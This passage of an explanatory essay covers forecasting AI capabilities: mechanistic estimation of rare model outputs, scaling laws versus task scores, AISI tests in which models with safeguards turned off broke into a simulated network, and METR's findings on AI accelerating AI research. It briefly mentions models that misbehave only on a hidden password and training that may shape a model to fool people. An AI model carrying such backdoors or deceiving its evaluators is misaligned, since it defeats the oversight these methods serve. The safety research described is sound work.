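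Search can also fail completely. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate, because the outputs behave as if they were random. A search might fail in the same way on a model that misbehaved only in response to a hidden password.

ARC has since had a clear success on a simpler problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve. They estimated each network's average output from its weights without running it.

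A single unit shows why this is possible. Many units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, whereas an estimate from 1,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.02. The algorithm does similar calculations for each layer in turn, tracking the averages of the activations, how they vary together and, for greater accuracy, how their distribution departs from a bell curve.

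Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the best version of the algorithm reduces the computation sampling needs by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer. The proof covers a simplified kind of unit, but their experiments used the usual kind. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run because nobody had optimized the code.

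The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that sampling is useless for probabilities well below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of samples. With about as much computation as *N* samples take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* with an error of less than 30 percent. With the computation needed for a million samples, it could therefore estimate the probability of some events that happen once in 100 million runs.

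These networks had about 330,000 weights and were untrained. In a wide random network, many small and nearly unrelated influences add up, so bell curves describe the activations well. Training creates specific combinations of units that work together, which the algorithm would miss unless something identified them. ARC is working on this problem and acknowledges that it is far from being able to handle frontier models.

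In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC writes that ARC has no general way to detect structure as training adds it, and doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to convey that structure to an estimator. Real inputs are another problem, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. The researcher would learn about the inputs from samples and reserve mechanistic methods for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the inputs that way.

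Even a perfect mechanistic estimate would therefore apply only to a specified range of inputs, as a sampling limit does, but that range could be much broader. Wu and Hilton suggest including every input that a model might conceivably receive in use, giving each at least a tiny probability, and estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. Sampling would be useless for this because it would almost never draw the dangerous inputs.

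### From loss to task scores

A mechanistic estimate needs a network's weights, so nobody can make one for a model that does not exist yet. Forecasts of later models usually rely on trends, and the most dependable trend is in pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

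A scaling law is a curve that relates loss to the resources used in training. A common form is *L* = *L*₀ + *AC*^(−α), where *C* is the amount of computation, *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and *A* and α are fitted constants. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before, have losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. If *L*₀ is 0.60, the loss above *L*₀ falls by a fifth each time, from 0.50 to 0.40 to 0.32. The curve then predicts a loss of about 0.86 for the next model.

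People want to know what that model will be able to do, but this is hard to predict from its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly improved. Sudden improvements cause forecasters the most trouble, because a line fitted to the flat part predicts no improvement.

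The trends also depended on details that seem unimportant. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code instead of web text, the ranking of two training datasets reversed on one task. Scores on common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which tested the same ability but differed in setup, including the number of answer choices.

The 39 percent measures how well a curve fits scores that researchers already have. It is not a success rate for forecasts, because a curve that fits those scores well could still fail to predict the next model's score. Lourie and colleagues also caution that their data came from just two projects and that better methods may make the trends more reliable.

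Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier research in which models pretrained on the same data had about the same capability when they had the same loss, even if they differed in size, design and how they split text into tokens. This resembles the ecologists' experience with transfer. The relationship between loss and capability holds while the process behind it stays constant, which here means that the models learn from the same data.

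### Models with the same loss but different abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend and proposed that developers use perplexity to set common limits on how far they advance before they can monitor their models better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76.

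Anthropic co-founder Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is excellent for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models as reported by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

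| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

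In this case, developers had changed how they trained the models after pretraining. A measurement taken before reinforcement learning cannot reflect what a model learns from it, so a simple process-based account, without any interpretability, would have been enough to show that the old relationship might fail. But this account could not have predicted the size of the effect. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated it for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best models overall, with a 95 percent range from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

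The relationship could weaken further if companies adopted a limit on loss. They would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, and they could change the measured loss by adjusting the training or the test format. Catch rates of northern cod became misleading in a similar way, as skippers got better at finding the remaining fish.

### A network that only the newer models could break into

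In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a sudden change in models' ability to attack computer networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

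The institute made a setup error that gave the models extra starting access to the network, and the network had no defenders. The results therefore overstate how easily the models could break into a real network of this kind. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error can't explain why the newer models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand attacks for some time. Evaluators could not have corrected that expectation using GPT-5.6 Sol's record. If Sol failed all 12 attempts, an evaluator could be 95 percent confident that its success rate was below about 22 percent, but this limit does not apply to a different model. A trend line fitted to scores of zero would also have predicted a score of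 zero for the next model.

A process-based model of the attack might have given some warning. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady improvement on single steps can then look like a sudden jump in success at complete attacks. An evaluator who measured the steps separately on successive models could have predicted the jump while every full attempt was still failing. Real attacks are more complicated, since a model can retry a step or find another route. The newer models may also have gained an ability that the older one lacked. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether the jump came from steady improvement or a new ability.

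Knowing the circuits in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have helped less, because GPT-6 Astra could succeed by different means. The progress measures for the small addition network changed well before its accuracy jumped, which shows that internal signs can precede a visible change. But Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network before they could define those measures.

### When AI speeds up its own development

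Even a trend that has held for years can break if the process that produces new models changes. After studying research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On that estimate, a line fitted to the earlier scores and extended by a year would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

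Other reasonable ways of handling the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. At the low end, there was hardly any acceleration to explain. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Scaling laws, straight lines through benchmark scores, and circuit diagrams of individual models all leave out this feedback, in which better models help researchers build the next ones sooner. An account of the research process would include it.

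Anthropic had anticipated the feedback. Its safety policy includes a threshold for the point at which AI doubles the pace of overall progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). But it was still unclear when the feedback would take effect. In a separate review of the company's August risk report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

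Cotra also finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The feedback gives this forecast a mechanism that a straight line lacks, but the forecast is sensitive to the feedback's strength and to anything that slows it down, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative.
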